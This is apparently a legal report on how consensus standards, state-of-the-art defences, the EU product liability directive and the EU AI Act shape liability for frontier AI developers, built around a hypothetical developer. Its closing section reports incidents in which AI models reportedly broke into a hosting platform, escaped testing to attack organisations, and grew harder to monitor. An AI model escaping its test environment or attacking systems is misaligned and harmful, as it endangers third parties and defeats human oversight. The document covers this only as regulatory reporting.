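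Hurwitz and Lu have the stronger argument. Fryc is right only when the plaintiff has no solid evidence to counter compliance, which can then decide the case, as *Howard* illustrates. How much a lagging standard protects a developer in practice therefore depends on how visible better practices are. A plaintiff can easily prove that competitors use a published test, but would struggle to prove that one laboratory has privately tried a technique, and may never learn that the technique exists. Choi makes a related point that, under the ordinary negligence standard, a reasonable developer need not adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice.

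### Claims about a defective product

Courts disagree about whether a jury in a product liability case should hear that the manufacturer followed a standard. The claim is supposed to concern the product, but following a standard may show only that the manufacturer was careful.

Pennsylvania takes the strictest view of compliance evidence. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (Mundy, 2023), a man fell through a six-foot mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed. He argued that users could accidentally turn the pins that held the platform in place. The manufacturer's expert was ready to testify that the scaffold met federal workplace rules and American National Standards Institute (ANSI) standards, and that most manufacturers used the same kind of pin. The trial judge excluded evidence of compliance. When jurors asked to examine a scaffold, the defence lawyers covered its certification stickers.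 The jury awarded $2.5 million, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the result.

Justice Mundy reasoned that evidence of care is irrelevant because strict liability applies even to a seller who has taken all possible care. She distinguished between a product's features and an organisation's approval of them. A manufacturer may still be able to show how strong a pin is, but it may not tell the jury that a standards body would approve the scaffold. Her ruling covers cases in which the jury weighs a product's risks against its usefulness, but not negligence claims. Sullivan had withdrawn his negligence claim at trial, leaving only the strict liability claim, for which the compliance evidence could be excluded.

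Only three of the six justices supported the reasoning of the opinion in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, so it carries less authority than Hurwitz and Lu suggest when they call it the court's holding. A fourth justice, Donohue (2023), agreed with the outcome on the record in that case, and the other two dissented. The lower appeals court's unanimous decision, which also excluded the evidence, still stands.

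Pennsylvania is also one of only two states that prohibit such evidence, according to *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States in Prohibiting Evidence*, a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The manufacturer told the court that at least 45 states admit it, while Sullivan's side counted 14 other state supreme courts that permit it in certain circumstances. The two figures measure different things.

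California admits the evidence for a limited purpose. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (Kruger, 2018), a driver lost control of a 2005 Toyota Tundra pickup and was left quadriplegic. He argued that the truck was defective because stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was not standard equipment. His expert estimated that it would cost $300 to $350 per truck, and one of Toyota's engineers had recommended making it standard. Toyota offered stability control as an option and told the jury that no competitor made it standard on pickups. The jury found for Toyota.

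The California Supreme Court allowed that evidence. Justice Kruger agreed that a manufacturer cannot defend a design by showing that it reasonably copied everyone else, since a product can have the same safety features as its rivals and still be defective. But competitors' independent choices may reflect their own research into cost, safety and practicality, the factors a jury has to weigh when it compares designs. The evidence can also help plaintiffs. Kim's lawyers had pointed out that all the major manufacturers fitted stability control as standard on sport-utility vehicles, and asked the jury to conclude that pickups needed it too.

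Judges can distinguish evidence that a design was sensible from evidence that the company was sensible more easily than jurors can apply that distinction. Jurors may have treated Toyota's evidence about its competitors as showing that the company was sensible, which the court prohibited. The evidence may also have made no difference, because Toyota argued that stability control would not have prevented this accident.

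ISO/IEC 42001 fits neither state's rule well. It is a management-system standard, almost entirely about the company's conduct, so a Pennsylvania judge applying Mundy's reasoning would have even more reason to exclude Kestrin's certificate than to exclude the sticker on a scaffold. A California judge might look for evidence about the cost or feasibility of a safer model, and the certificate contains very little. A performance standard that set a maximum rate of false log entries would be far more useful to Kestrin in California, because a test result bears directly on the design. In Pennsylvania, Kestrin could probably present the measured error rate but not the fact that it met the standard's limit.

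### Standards published after the harm

Standards bodies often update a lagging standard after the product has hurt someone. Whether the plaintiff can use the new version depends on what she wants to prove.

In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let the plaintiffs rely on an ANSI standard that appeared after the manufacturer had made the machine. They used its stability requirements to argue that a safer design had been feasible, not to show what the manufacturer should have known. The plaintiff in *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002) did try to prove knowledge with a later standard, but the Mississippi Supreme Court ruled that an IEEE standard published in 1975 could not, by itself, prove what was widely known in 1974.

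Both rulings make sense. If a committee describes a workable test in 2028 that uses only equipment available in 2026, the test was probably possible in 2026. But the publication does not show whether developers had heard of the test in 2026, which matters in negligence cases and when a defendant pleads that the danger was unknown.

Slow drafting makes the rule in *Fillingane* harder on plaintiffs. When a committee takes three or four years to agree on a text, the text usually includes things its members knew long before publication, but the publication date doesn't show when they learned them. Minutes and early drafts might show this, but European committees keep theirs confidential. The technician would do better with dated research papers and the reports that Kestrin's competitors published about their own models.

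AI complicates this because a developer can change a model after releasing it. Courts in traditional product cases usually look at the date of manufacture or sale. Hurwitz and Lu expect disputes over which date counts for a system that changes continually. If Kestrin adds the missing test a month after the accident, the technician will say this proves the test was possible all along. Kestrin will reply that using the improvement against it would punish a company for fixing a fault. Courts already have rules on evidence of later repairs to manage this conflict, but they will have to apply those rules far more often when updates are frequent.

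### Punitive damages

Compliance seems to help most clearly when a plaintiff seeks punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant. The plaintiff generally has to show something worse than carelessness, such as conscious disregard for people's safety. A company that followed a recognised standard can argue that it was trying to be safe. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts generally reject punitive damages in that situation. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), for example, a federal court dismissed the punitive damages claim before trial because the forklift met both ANSI and federal workplace standards.

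Fryc lists three exceptions, all involving what the defendant knew. In *General Motors v. Moseley* (1994), the manufacturer followed industry standards but resisted safer designs for economic reasons. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), the company knew that a risk remained and neither warned people nor fixed it. In *Uniroyal Goodrich v. Ford* (1995), the manufacturer met the standards but knowingly endangered people.

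A certificate therefore protects a frontier developer best against punishment for dangers the developer had not noticed. If Kestrin's engineers had proposed the maintenance-log test and managers had refused so that they could release the model two weeks earlier, the case would resemble Fryc's description of *Moseley*. If the engineers had run the test, seen the model fail and not told customers, the case would resemble *Flax*.

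The exceptions could discourage testing. A developer that finds a fault through testing and releases the model anyway risks punitive damages, while one that never tested can show its certificate and plead good faith. Liability for ordinary compensation encourages testing, since a jury can find a company negligent for failing to run a test that careful competitors used. The safest legal course is to run the test and act on the result, but that is also the most expensive course before any lawsuit.

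### Early cases about AI

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, shows that a claim can proceed without a settled standard. The teenager's mother alleged that the company could foresee harm to a minor who formed a relationship with its chatbot but had failed to build in protections. The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. At an early stage of the case, the court declined to treat all of the chatbot's output as protected speech.

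Hurwitz and Lu use the case to ask what would count as industry custom when the danger is psychological and a few young companies make all the products. The case reportedly settled on undisclosed terms before any court answered that question. Such settlements may prompt companies to change their products, but they leave the next judge without a ruling on how much weight an AI standard deserves.

*Benavides v. Tesla*, a case over Tesla's driver-assistance system, went to a jury. The plaintiffs were Dillon Angulo and the estate of Naibel Benavides Leon, who died in a crash. Tesla wanted to rely on SAE J3016, an engineering society's document that sorts driving automation into levels. Tesla argued that its system was "level 2" under J3016, which meant that the driver had to supervise it at all times. The plaintiffs asked the judge to exclude J3016 as unfairly prejudicial, but she allowed Tesla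 to use it.

The jury nevertheless ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million in August 2025. Tesla then asked the judge to overturn the verdict, reduce it or order a new trial. The verdict does not show how jurors viewed J3016. The standard classifies systems but does not set a level of safety, so a level 2 system can still do too little to keep a driver's attention on the road.

J3016 has also helped plaintiffs. In a separate class action about Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" marketing, the parties argued over whether the company's statements implied a higher level of automation than its cars had. A standard can be used to judge what a company told its customers, even when it has little to do with how the product was built. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a federal court in Maryland allowed expert evidence that a company had advertised compliance with safety standards without testing for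 it. If Kestrin's sales staff had told the chemical plant that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate meant the model's records were reliable, the technician's lawyers would want to show the jury the certificate.

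## When can a developer plead that it met the state of the art?

A developer whose certificate does little to persuade a court can still argue that nobody could have done better at the time. Lawyers call this the state-of-the-art defence. Some laws let it defeat a claim outright, so it can help a developer much more than evidence of compliance. But "state of the art" has at least three meanings: what most firms in a trade do, the best that anyone could feasibly have done, and the most advanced knowledge available.

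Which meaning of "state of the art" applies could decide the injured technician's case against Kestrin. Suppose a university group had described the error and one competitor had tested for it, but everyone else, including Kestrin, had ignored it. Kestrin would have matched the industry's usual practice but fallen short of both the best feasible practice and the research. A consensus standard would usually help Kestrin only if "state of the art" meant the industry's usual practice.

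### The Kalkar ladder

The clearest account of these meanings comes from the German Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The owner of a farm within a mile of a nuclear reactor had sued to have its licence revoked. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every precaution necessary in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. A lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria, but the Constitutional Court upheld the wording. It reasoned that rigid rules would hold back both technical progress and safety.

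The judges described three ways for a legislature to tie a law to changing technology. The least demanding refers to "generally recognized technical rules". An agency or court then only has to find out what most practising technicians think, but the judges warned that this test lags behind technology. A law can instead refer to the "state of the art", which includes measures that are not yet generally recognized or proven in practice. This is harder for agencies and courts to apply, because they may have to resolve disputes that still divide the experts.

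The Atomic Energy Act went further still by referring to existing scientific knowledge. Schmitz explains in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, a paper on IT security law, that this highest level includes the latest findings even if no one can yet apply them.

Consensus standards normally belong at the lowest level, the generally accepted rules. Schmitz notes a rebuttable presumption that technical standards such as DIN norms, Germany's national standards, represent those rules. This presumption fits standards that are developed through broad agreement.

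Safety measures also move into less demanding categories as they age. A test for false maintenance logs would start as a research finding, become the state of the art when a developer used it, and become a generally accepted rule once most developers ran it. A committee that began work at the research stage might not publish a standard until the test was routine.

Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, takes a more favorable view of standards. Its guidance lets operators of critical infrastructure determine the state of the art from existing DIN or ISO standards, or from examples proven in practice. The two views are compatible if the standard is recent, because a new standard may describe the best measures in use. As practice improves, the standard becomes a weaker guide. ISO/IEC 42001 is hard to place on the ladder because it is a management-system standard.

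The Kalkar decision concerned what a regulator must demand before issuing a licence, and it does not bind a court hearing an injury claim. The ladder of standards is still useful in such a claim. When a level defines the developer's duty, a higher one requires more precautions, and when it defines a defence, a higher one makes that defence harder to prove.

### Unknowable dangers in US law

American courts have disagreed about whether a company should pay for harm from a danger that nobody could have discovered. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), workers sued asbestos companies for failing to warn them. Some of the exposure dated back to the 1930s. The companies answered that until the 1960s doctors had thought the danger was limited to textile mills, where workers breathed far more asbestos dust. The court accepted this for the sake of argument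 but still rejected the defence. It reasoned that strict liability depends on whether the product was safe, and that ignorance of a danger does not make a product safer.

The court also gave three practical reasons. Manufacturers, unlike sick workers, can insure themselves and spread the cost through prices. Juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered in a given year. And because the state of the art is "partly determined by how much industry invests in safety research", a company that could plead ignorance would have less reason to look for dangers.

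The last reason applies strongly to frontier AI, because the companies that train the models also do much of the research on their failures. If all of them neglected a type of test, the danger it would have revealed would remain unknown, and each company could plead that the danger was undiscoverable. But while liability for unknowable dangers may encourage a developer to spend more on safety research in general, it does not show which precaution to take. The asbestos companies also argued that nobody can price an unpredictable risk. The court saw some truth in this, but preferred a general rise in insurance premiums to leaving the victims with the cost.

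The New Jersey Supreme Court retreated from its *Beshada* ruling two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984). The plaintiff's teeth had turned grey because her father, a doctor, had given her an antibiotic when she was a small child, between 1960 and 1963. She blamed Declomycin, a tetracycline whose maker had not warned of the effect. The court held that a manufacturer has to warn only of dangers it knew about or should have known about from reasonably available or obtainable information. It did not overrule *Beshada*, but limited it to the circumstances of that case.

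The defence that remains after *Feldman* is hard to establish. The manufacturer must prove that the information was not reasonably available, and the court holds it to the standard of an expert who keeps up with research. The manufacturer may also have to run its own tests and warn existing customers about dangers that emerge after the sale.

The court needed little evidence. A 1956 paper had found tetracycline in the growing bones and teeth of mice. In 1959 another researcher reported dark staining in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses. The company's expert objected that only controlled studies could show what Declomycin did to permanent teeth. But in November 1962 the company itself proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) left Declomycin out of the warning for lack of clinical evidence, and the company did not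 add it until December 1963.

The court found overwhelming evidence that the company knew enough to warn doctors by mid-November 1962, and ordered a new trial. It also thought the FDA's rules had not prevented the company from warning earlier. The official label had lagged a year behind what the company knew, and the company could not use the label as an excuse. A developer that learned of a fault while waiting for a standards committee to describe it would be in a similar position.

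State legislatures have written their own versions of the defence. Missouri's statute, as published on FindLaw, allows it only against strict-liability claims for failure to warn. It is a complete defence to such a claim if the danger was unknown and could not reasonably have been discovered when the product entered the market.

FindLaw's *Nebraska Revised Statutes Chapter 25. Courts; Civil Procedure § 25-21,182* has a broader defence that covers design, testing and labelling. It protects a company that conformed to the "generally recognized and prevailing" state of the art in its industry, but defines state of the art as the "best technology reasonably available at the time". These two phrases belong to different levels of the Kalkar ladder. If four of five developers skip a cheap test, those four have followed the prevailing practice without using the best technology. Kestrin would rely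 on the first phrase, while the injured technician would rely on the definition.

### The EU's new product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs those that reached it earlier. A correction in May 2026 settled the starting day, which the original wording had left slightly unclear. Member states have until the same day to bring national laws into force. One private party generally cannot enforce a directive against another, so someone injured in a country that missed the deadline might have to rely on older national rules until that country adopted the new ones.

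A developer that substantially changes a model already on sale in 2027 would probably bring it under the new directive. Under the recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide a directive's interpretation) in the Council of the EU's text, a substantial modification through an update or continuous learning counts as putting the product on the market again.

The directive expressly covers software, so Kestrin would find it harder in Europe than in the United States to argue that its model is not a product. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The technician could claim for her burns, but the plant could not use the directive to recover the cost of equipment it used only for business.

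Under Article 7(3), a product is not defective solely because a better one exists or appears later. Kestrin could use this rule if the technician's only evidence were a competitor's safer model. The rule would help Kestrin less if she also showed that the error was dangerous and that a known test would have caught it.

#### What counts as discoverable

Under the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), a company escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The 1985 directive had a similar defence, which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted in a case the European Commission brought against the United Kingdom in the 1990s. The Commission argued that the UK had weakened the test by making it depend on what a reasonable producer would discover with its industry's usual precautions.

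BIICL's *Commission v UK*, a case summary from a British research institute, records that Britain won because the Commission had not shown that British courts would apply the law so loosely. The Court still said that the test is objective, so the result doesn't depend on an industry's normal precautions or on what the producer itself knew. Knowledge counts only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation, and the Court left national courts to work out what "accessible" means.

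Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court in the case, thought it unrealistic to expect a European producer to know about a study that a researcher in Manchuria had published in Chinese in a local journal. He contrasted it with a study in an international English-language journal. AI preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, are usually free, in English and easy to search for, so a frontier developer could hardly argue that one was as inaccessible as the Manchurian study.

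The developer would have a better argument if it challenged the quality of the research. Many preprints are wrong, and a court might hesitate to treat one unconfirmed result as part of the state of knowledge. But it could instead conclude, as in *Feldman*, that an early warning was enough to make the defect discoverable by further testing.

The recitals in the Council of the EU's text of the new directive refer to the "most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible", which is close to the top of the Kalkar ladder. A hazard's absence from a standard is therefore poor evidence that nobody could have discovered it. If a standard does mention the hazard, that would badly damage the defence, since anyone can buy the document. But if a rival had found the false-log error and kept it secret, Kestrin could argue that the knowledge was not accessible. Publishing safety research therefore makes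 the defence harder for every developer, including the one that publishes.

#### Updates and continuing control

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11(2) of the European Union's directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, provided the cause is within the manufacturer's control. A company has control if it can supply updates itself or through someone else. Kestrin therefore could not escape liability by proving that its February model was safe and that an October update caused the error.

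Continuing control also affects the development-risk defence, but the wording is ambiguous. Article 11(1)(e) refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A developer might argue that "or" lets it choose the earlier date, when people knew less. The matching recital mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the developer must keep up with research for as long as it controls the model. This reading also fits better with Article 11(2), because a developer that is liable for missing updates can hardly ignore research published since the release. No court has ruled on the point.

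Article 18 allows member states to remove the development-risk defence. A country that already makes companies liable for undiscoverable defects can keep its rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. A new rule must be proportionate, serve the public interest and cover only specific categories of products. The country may also have to wait six months for the Commission's opinion. A government could try to make frontier models one of those categories. Developers would then be liable for undiscoverable defects, as the asbestos companies were in *Beshada*.

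#### Compliance with legal requirements

Article 11(1)(d) provides a separate defence for a company whose product is defective because it complied with the law. According to the recital, compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect. A developer might succeed if a law prescribed a particular safeguard and that safeguard caused the accident.

A lagging standard seldom stops a developer from taking better precautions. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and it did not prevent Kestrin from testing for false logs. The position is less clear for harmonised standards. The Court of Justice treats them as part of EU law, so a developer could argue that they are legal requirements it had to follow. That argument is weak if the developer could have complied in another way, and weaker still if the standard only failed to require a better precaution. The AI Act's presumption of conformity does not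 change this.

#### Evidence and presumptions

An injured person rarely knows what a developer tested. Under Article 9 of the European Union's directive, someone who makes a plausible claim can obtain relevant evidence from the defendant, but only what is necessary and proportionate. Courts can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them. According to the recitals in the Council of the EU's text, the defendant may also have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has.

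The technician could ask for Kestrin's test results and for messages about the preprint. If a Kestrin employee sat on a standards committee, the technician might also obtain the committee's confidential drafts and minutes from Kestrin's files. A developer's records can therefore become evidence against it, which may affect what it chooses to investigate.

If Kestrin failed to disclose relevant evidence, Article 10 would require the court to presume that the model was defective. The same presumption applies when a product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or when an obvious malfunction caused the damage. ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, so departing from it would not trigger the presumption. The technician could argue that a false inspection record is an obvious malfunction, but the recital's example, a glass bottle that explodes in normal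 use, is a much more obvious one.

Another presumption may matter more for AI. The court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The technician would not have to explain how Kestrin's model works. Kestrin could rebut any of these presumptions, and even if it failed, it could still try to prove the development-risk defence.

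### A dated example

Suppose Kestrin releases the model as an online service in Europe and the United States on 1 February 2027. Nobody has yet reported that models of this kind record inspections that never took place. On 10 May a preprint describes the error and a cheap test for it. One competitor adopts the test in September. Kestrin updates its model in July and October but never runs the test or warns customers. The valve fails and injures the technician on 14 March 2028. A consensus standard first mentions the hazard in March 2030.

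If "state of the art" means common industry practice, Kestrin wins, because only one developer was running the test when the accident happened. If it means the best that was feasible, the outcome depends on the date, because no test existed in February 2027, but by the October update a competitor was using one and Kestrin could have done the same. If it means the most advanced knowledge available, Kestrin probably loses from 10 May 2027, when the preprint appeared.

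Kestrin might lose on that last meaning even if the court looked only at the day of release, because a defect can be discoverable before anyone has discovered it. The technician could argue that in February 2027 Kestrin could have compared the model's records with a list of actual inspections, which required no new science. Kestrin would answer that a general-purpose model can fail in countless ways and that nobody had reason to check for this failure. How far a developer must search is likely to be a central dispute in AI cases, and no court has settled it.

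The results under particular laws depend on more than the meaning of "state of the art". The table assumes that a US court treats the model as a product where the law applies only to products, and that the technician can prove causation. To prove causation for the warning claims, she would need to show that a warning would have led the plant to check the valve.

| Law | Knowledge or practice that counts | Likely winner | What no court has decided |
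|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence | What a reasonable developer would have known and done before the accident | Technician, if the jury thinks Kestrin should have acted on the preprint | Whether one AI preprint is enough |
| New Jersey warning claim under *Beshada* | None, because ignorance is no defence | Technician | Whether the rule could ever apply to AI after *Feldman* |
| New Jersey warning claim under *Feldman* | Information reasonably available, including after the sale | Technician | How quickly an AI developer must react to new research |
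| Missouri strict-liability warning claim | What was reasonably discoverable when the product entered the market | Kestrin, if the release date counts and the error was not discoverable then | Whether an update restarts the clock |
| Nebraska design or testing claim | State of the art when the specific product was first sold | Kestrin on the release date; probably the technician if the October version counts | Which version of an online model is the "specific product" |
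| EU directive with the development-risk defence | The most advanced accessible knowledge, probably throughout Kestrin's control | Technician | Whether a preprint is accessible knowledge, and what "or" means in Article 11(1)(e) |
| EU directive where a country has validly removed the defence | None, because an undiscoverable defect is no excuse | Technician | Whether frontier models can form a permitted category for a new rule |

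The 2030 standard does not protect Kestrin in any of these cases. In the United States, the technician might even use it as evidence that the test was feasible earlier. If a court instead treated the standard as the complete state of the art, the court would excuse accidents of this kind for almost three years after the preprint appeared. During that time, a developer could skip the test to save money without increasing its liability.

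The US results are the least certain, because several statutes assume that a company sells a finished object on a particular day. Kestrin would argue that a fixed release date lets companies know what the law expects of them. The technician would reply that the February model no longer existed by the time of the accident, and that the version that failed dated from October. Nebraska's reference to the "specific product" gives her some support. The date matters less under the Iowa Legislature's *668.12 Liability for products*, which makes conformity with the state of the art a defence but does not reduce a company's duty to warn about what it learns later.

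In Europe, much would depend on how Kestrin distributed the model. If it ran the model as an online service, it could correct a fault for every customer at once. If it sold copies for customers to run on their own computers, it could offer a corrected version but might be unable to install it. The European Union's directive treats the ability to supply updates as control, so Kestrin could remain responsible long after a customer had downloaded the model. According to the recitals in the Council of the EU's text, Kestrin should not be liable for the lack of an update if it supplied one and the owner did not install it. Developers therefore have a reason to keep testing released models and to send out corrections promptly, even when no standard requires them to.

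## What protection do standards give under the EU AI Act?

Under the AI Act, a provider (a company that develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market) normally has to show that it complies. Following a harmonised standard gives it a presumption of conformity, which shifts that burden to the authorities. No frontier developer can claim this presumption for a model yet, because there is no harmonised standard for general-purpose models. Frontier developers rely instead on the code of practice, which protects them less but may require more of them.

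### From request to presumption

The process starts when the Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard and specifies which legal requirements it should cover. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, Commission officials attend the committee's meetings and point out problems, but they do not help draft the standard. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission reviews its substance. If the text accurately reflects the law, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, and an annex shows which clause covers which requirement of the Act.

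The annex matters because, under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, following harmonised standards creates a presumption of conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover" a requirement. Suppose Kestrin also sold a system for screening job applicants and followed a harmonised standard on record-keeping. The authorities would have to presume that the system kept adequate records, but not that it was accurate.

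The wording of Article 40 also leaves a gap. Under its first paragraph, high-risk systems that meet harmonised standards are presumed to conform with Section 2 of the relevant chapter, which contains the requirements for the systems themselves. The duty to run a quality management system is in Section 3. EN 18286, the first harmonised standard to take effect, covers quality management, so read literally, Article 40 gives no presumption for following it. Legislators seem to have assumed that the presumption applies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, added a passage to Article 40 about a presumption covering both sections but left the first paragraph unchanged. A court would probably follow the apparent purpose and apply the presumption to both.

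Applying harmonised standards can also save a company the cost of an outside assessment. Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply these standards. After the July 2026 amendments, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps that option only if it also applies harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, that cover all the requirements in Section 2. If neither exists by August 2028, when the duties for these products begin, these manufacturers will need an outside assessor.

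### When a standard is missing or inadequate

The substitute for a standard is a common specification, which the Commission writes itself. According to *Article 41* on the European Commission's website, the Commission can write one only if it has asked for a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, or delivered something that departs from the request or does too little to protect fundamental rights. The Commission must also have no prospect of publishing a reference to a suitable standard within a reasonable period.

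A common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but a provider that departs from it must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. When the Commission publishes the reference of a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the specification. A weaker standard could therefore replace a demanding specification if the Commission accepted the standard as adequate. The Commission cannot currently adopt common specifications for frontier models under Article 41, because it has not requested a standard for them.

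If a published standard turns out to be inadequate, a member state or the European Parliament can object under Article 11 of the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation. The Commission then consults experts and decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. A researcher who has found a better test cannot object directly and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do so.

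An objector has to show that the standard fails to satisfy the law, and pointing to a better test is not enough. For high-risk systems, however, the law's requirements apply in the light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", as the European Commission noted in its request for standards. An objector could therefore argue that a standard no longer satisfies those requirements once most experts have adopted a better test.

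National authorities can act against a high-risk system without waiting for this procedure. Article 82 lets them order a company to deal with a system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, so the presumption is weaker than a safe harbour, even against regulators. If an authority restricts a system because of shortcomings in a standard, and the Commission finds the restriction justified, the Commission must start the objection procedure itself.

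### What the code of practice gives frontier developers

Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, mainly on documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard "is published". A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

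Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only models with systemic risk. In a statement accompanying the chapter, the experts who led the drafting said they had expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have duties under it.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and TechInformed found no Chinese developers among the early signatories.

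In its *General FAQ* on signing the code, the European Commission promises that, for signatories, it will focus enforcement on whether they follow the code. Other providers have to explain how their measures meet the law, for example by comparing them with the code, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. Article 101 of the Act gives some basis for that expectation, since it requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

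In its FAQ on standards, the Commission calls the presumption of conformity "unique to harmonised standards", so signing the code of practice does not give a provider one. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory had kept to the code and still broken the law, without having to rebut a presumption. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, overstates the benefit of signing when it describes it as a presumption of conformity.

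The code also does not bind anyone who has not signed it. The original Act let the Commission approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the Union (European Union, 2024). The July 2026 amendments removed that power, and the Commission now only assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and the Commission must invite them to sign each updated version.

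#### The state of the art in the safety chapter

Signatories to the code promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. Samwald and colleagues add that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, interprets this as a duty to exceed best practice, because the code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology. That standard ranks clearly above the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, which applies to high-risk systems, in the German court's hierarchy.

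A signatory has to reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. A serious incident or near miss can be such a reason, even if it involved a similar model from another company.

The code's weak point is that it sets no common limit on systemic risk. Each developer proposes its own criteria for how much is acceptable and has to justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Two signatories could therefore run equally advanced tests, get the same result and reach different decisions about release.

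### Would a harmonised standard ask for more?

When it first took effect, a harmonised standard for frontier models might well require more than the code does, at least in ways the AI Office could enforce. The Commission wants harmonised standards to contain reproducible tests. A standard could, for example, set a maximum success rate for a model's attempts to break out of a test environment. The AI Office could measure that rate, whereas a developer accused of falling behind the state of the art can argue at length about what the state of the art is.

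The comparison would change as testing improved. Suppose a committee chooses a break-out test in 2027, researchers publish a harder test in 2029 that some models fail despite passing the older one, and the standard takes effect in 2030. Under the code, a signatory would have to consider the harder test at its next framework assessment, no more than a year after publication. Under the standard, a developer that ran only the 2027 test would still start with a presumption in its favour.

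The AI Office could still try to rebut that presumption, since Article 55 requires evaluations "reflecting the state of the art" whatever the standard contains. But it would have to argue that a test the Commission had just approved was out of date. Officials would probably do this only if the test was far behind the state of the art or an accident had already exposed the gap.

The code is also easier to change. Drafting it took about nine months, far less than EN 18286 took, and the AI Office will review it at least every two years. The Commission can add detail between reviews. In October 2026 it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026), a report with a checklist for deciding who in a company is responsible for overseeing and managing risk.

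A consensus standard would therefore probably require less of developers in fast-moving areas such as testing for dangerous capabilities. It would do less harm, and might help, with duties that change slowly, such as keeping incident records. Article 40 allows a standard to cover only some of the obligations, but Article 55(2) does not make clear whether providers could still rely on the code of practice for the rest. It is also unclear whether "published" in Article 55(2) refers to the standard itself or to its reference in the Official Journal.

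### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Later that month the Commission used its new powers for the first time, asking leading developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission did not name the companies.

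Euractiv noted that the requests came a few weeks after security incidents at several leading laboratories. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

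In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information about these incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions from the Commission about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

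On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual sales, as Stanciuc notes. Both companies have faced close questioning even though they had signed the code.

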